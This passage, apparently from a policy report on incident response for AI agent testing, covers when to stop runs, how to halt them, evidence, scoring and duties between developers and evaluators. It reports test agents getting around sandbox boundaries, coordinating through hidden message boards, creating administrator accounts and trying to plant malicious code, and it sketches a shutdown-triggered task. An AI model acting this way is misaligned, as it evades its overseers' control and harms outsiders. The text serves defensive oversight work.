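A responder with authority to stop a run may still hesitate if nobody has said what justifies stopping it. Lu's conditions, such as a risk to real people or systems, are general. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation are more specific and include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The message board that responders found on 27 June would have counted as unauthorised coordination.

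Each condition should be something a responder can check quickly. "Suspicious network behaviour" invites an argument, while "a successful connection to an address outside the permitted list" can be settled from a log. A usable rule would also state the action and the people responsible. For example:

If an agent receives a reply from an address outside the permitted list, the software stops the run and blocks new runs of the same task. The responder on duty checks other runs that use the same network. A security lead and a safety lead must both approve a restart.

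NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a written policy that assigns responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. They also want testers to score incidents by severity, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so two testers may rate similar events differently for some time. This matters less within a single organisation, as long as everyone on the rota uses the same scale.

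The agencies apply the practices to incidents and to near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July could have counted as near-misses, and a rule requiring someone to investigate near-misses would have applied before OpenAI restarted its tests.

Written conditions for stopping a run can't cover everything an agent may do. Staff should be required to stop a run when one of these conditions is met, but they should also be free to stop it for a reason nobody has listed.

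### Stopping a whole class of runs

A decision to stop is of limited use if the responder has to find thousands of agents one at a time. OpenAI is developing tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. A tool that stops every run of a given model would work only if the company had a complete list of where that model was running. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model for several days.

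Staff should first block new launches, because the scheduling software may otherwise replace each run they stop. They can then stop the current runs, revoke the agents' credentials and look for anything the agents left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, all of which would have remained if the responders had only ended the runs.

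Lu proposes that the test environment record all the work an agent starts, schedules or hands to others, so that a shutdown controller can cancel it. An agent could have set up a program to start a task when the agent stops sending a regular signal. Stopping the agent would then trigger the task, so the controller has to disable the task first. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work, which is one reason not to run evaluations on systems that other teams depend on.

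Containing a single machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the difficulties raised at the NIST workshop, along with the need to revoke credentials. Testers need help from the affected system's owner to deal with anything an agent has already done outside their network.

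Deleting a sandbox removes the agent quickly but may destroy the records that explain what it did. The US agencies advise preserving model weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Where possible, staff should cut the sandbox's connections and freeze it before deleting anything. If an agent is still harming an outsider and these steps would take too long, staff should delete the sandbox and accept the loss of evidence.

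Before restarting, staff should check that the monitor, the logs, the network restrictions and the shutdown tool all work. Lu also recommends reviewing any saved state that the new runs will reuse. The review should cover the model too, because rebuilding a server, as OpenAI did in July, doesn't remove what a model has learned in training.

### Stopping early and measuring full ability

Evaluators have a legitimate reason to let a run continue, because an agent stopped after two hours might have solved the task in the third. If they often stop runs and count the stopped runs as failures, they may underestimate a dangerous model's capabilities and choose safeguards that are too weak.

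Stopping runs early makes an agent's success rate uncertain. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and testers stop another ten runs before the end. Its true success rate is between 40 per cent, if it would have failed all ten, and 50 per cent, if it would have solved them all. Excluding the stopped runs gives 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent, but this assumes the agent would have solved the stopped tasks at the same rate as the others. It probably wouldn't have, because agents are more likely to leave a task's scope when the task is hard or impossible.

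Testers should report the range and repeat the stopped tasks only if the difference would affect a decision. If a company would apply its strictest safeguards to any model that scores above 30 per cent, the ten missing results would not affect its decision. If the threshold is 45 per cent, they might, and the company could repeat the ten tasks in a tighter sandbox. AISI's July tests had unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so stopping those runs would have left about 8 per cent of the results uncertain. That loss is tolerable because the actions can be serious, and in one run an agent tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project.

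In Lu's example of a run that may continue, an agent escapes an inner sandbox but remains in a controlled environment, where it might look for another route or recruit another agent. Evaluators should decide whether to allow this before the test, while nobody is under pressure to rescue a result. They also need evidence, from a source the agent cannot reach, that the outer boundary still holds. OpenAI's responders had no such evidence in June, when agents already controlled a server connected to other parts of the network.

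### Tests run by outside evaluators

When a developer hires another company to test its model, each may assume that the other is monitoring the tests. The open connection in Irregular's tests of Claude went unnoticed for about three months. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

The developer controls the model and can usually read its full reasoning, while an evaluator that supplies the environment controls the sandbox and its network, so neither can easily do the whole job alone. It would make sense to divide the work according to what each can see and stop.

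| Duty | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The model's reasoning and tool calls | The network, the sandbox and its host machines |
| Stop | Cut off the model's output | Close the connections and freeze the sandbox |
| Keep | Transcripts, model version and safeguard settings | Network records, target list and environment version |
| Tell | The evaluator, and anyone the developer finds its model has affected | The developer, and other customers who used the same faulty environment |

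Either side should be able to stop a run without the other's consent. They also need a shared contact who can be reached at all hours, and a contract that says which side is primarily responsible for monitoring. Otherwise, two sides that each monitor only part of a run can both miss the same problem. In the Irregular tests, an alert that combined Claude's written doubts about its targets with network records would have been much stronger than one based on either source alone.

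Developers and independent evaluators may both object to sharing this much information. A developer may not want an outside company to see an unreleased model's reasoning, and an evaluator may not want the developer to watch its test live, in case the developer learns the tasks and trains on them. They could exchange only alerts and the few records needed to judge each one, with full access only after an incident.

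Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers a fault. Anthropic could investigate its earliest cases because it had kept transcripts for at least twelve weeks. The commentary in SC Media warns that logs may expire and that nobody may have recorded which runs used a changed configuration. It recommends that each run's record include the network policy, environment version, targets, model and safeguard settings, and whether other customers shared the environment. A customer could then require the evaluator to check which past runs a newly discovered fault had affected.

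The commentary also proposes a broader duty to notify. Contracts often require notice only if something goes wrong in the customer's own test, but a fault found in one customer's test may affect everyone who used the same environment. Anthropic had identified its six runs by 24 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. Irregular may not have known enough to warn OpenAI sooner, but a contract could have required a warning about the open connection before anyone had confirmed that it caused harm. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

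Testers also need to hear from victims. The US agencies recommend that testers set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, yet the two companies didn't connect the attack with OpenAI's tests until 20 July. With a channel staffed by someone who could look up that server and stop the runs using it, they might have made the connection sooner.

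The developer or evaluator should notify victims as soon as they are identified, because they may need to replace stolen credentials or remove malicious software. The two organizations should agree beforehand which of them will do this, since arguing about blame then would prolong the victims' exposure. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate. This sharing is voluntary except where existing law requires it, so a tester that uses the same supplier may not learn of a near-miss unless its own contract requires notice.
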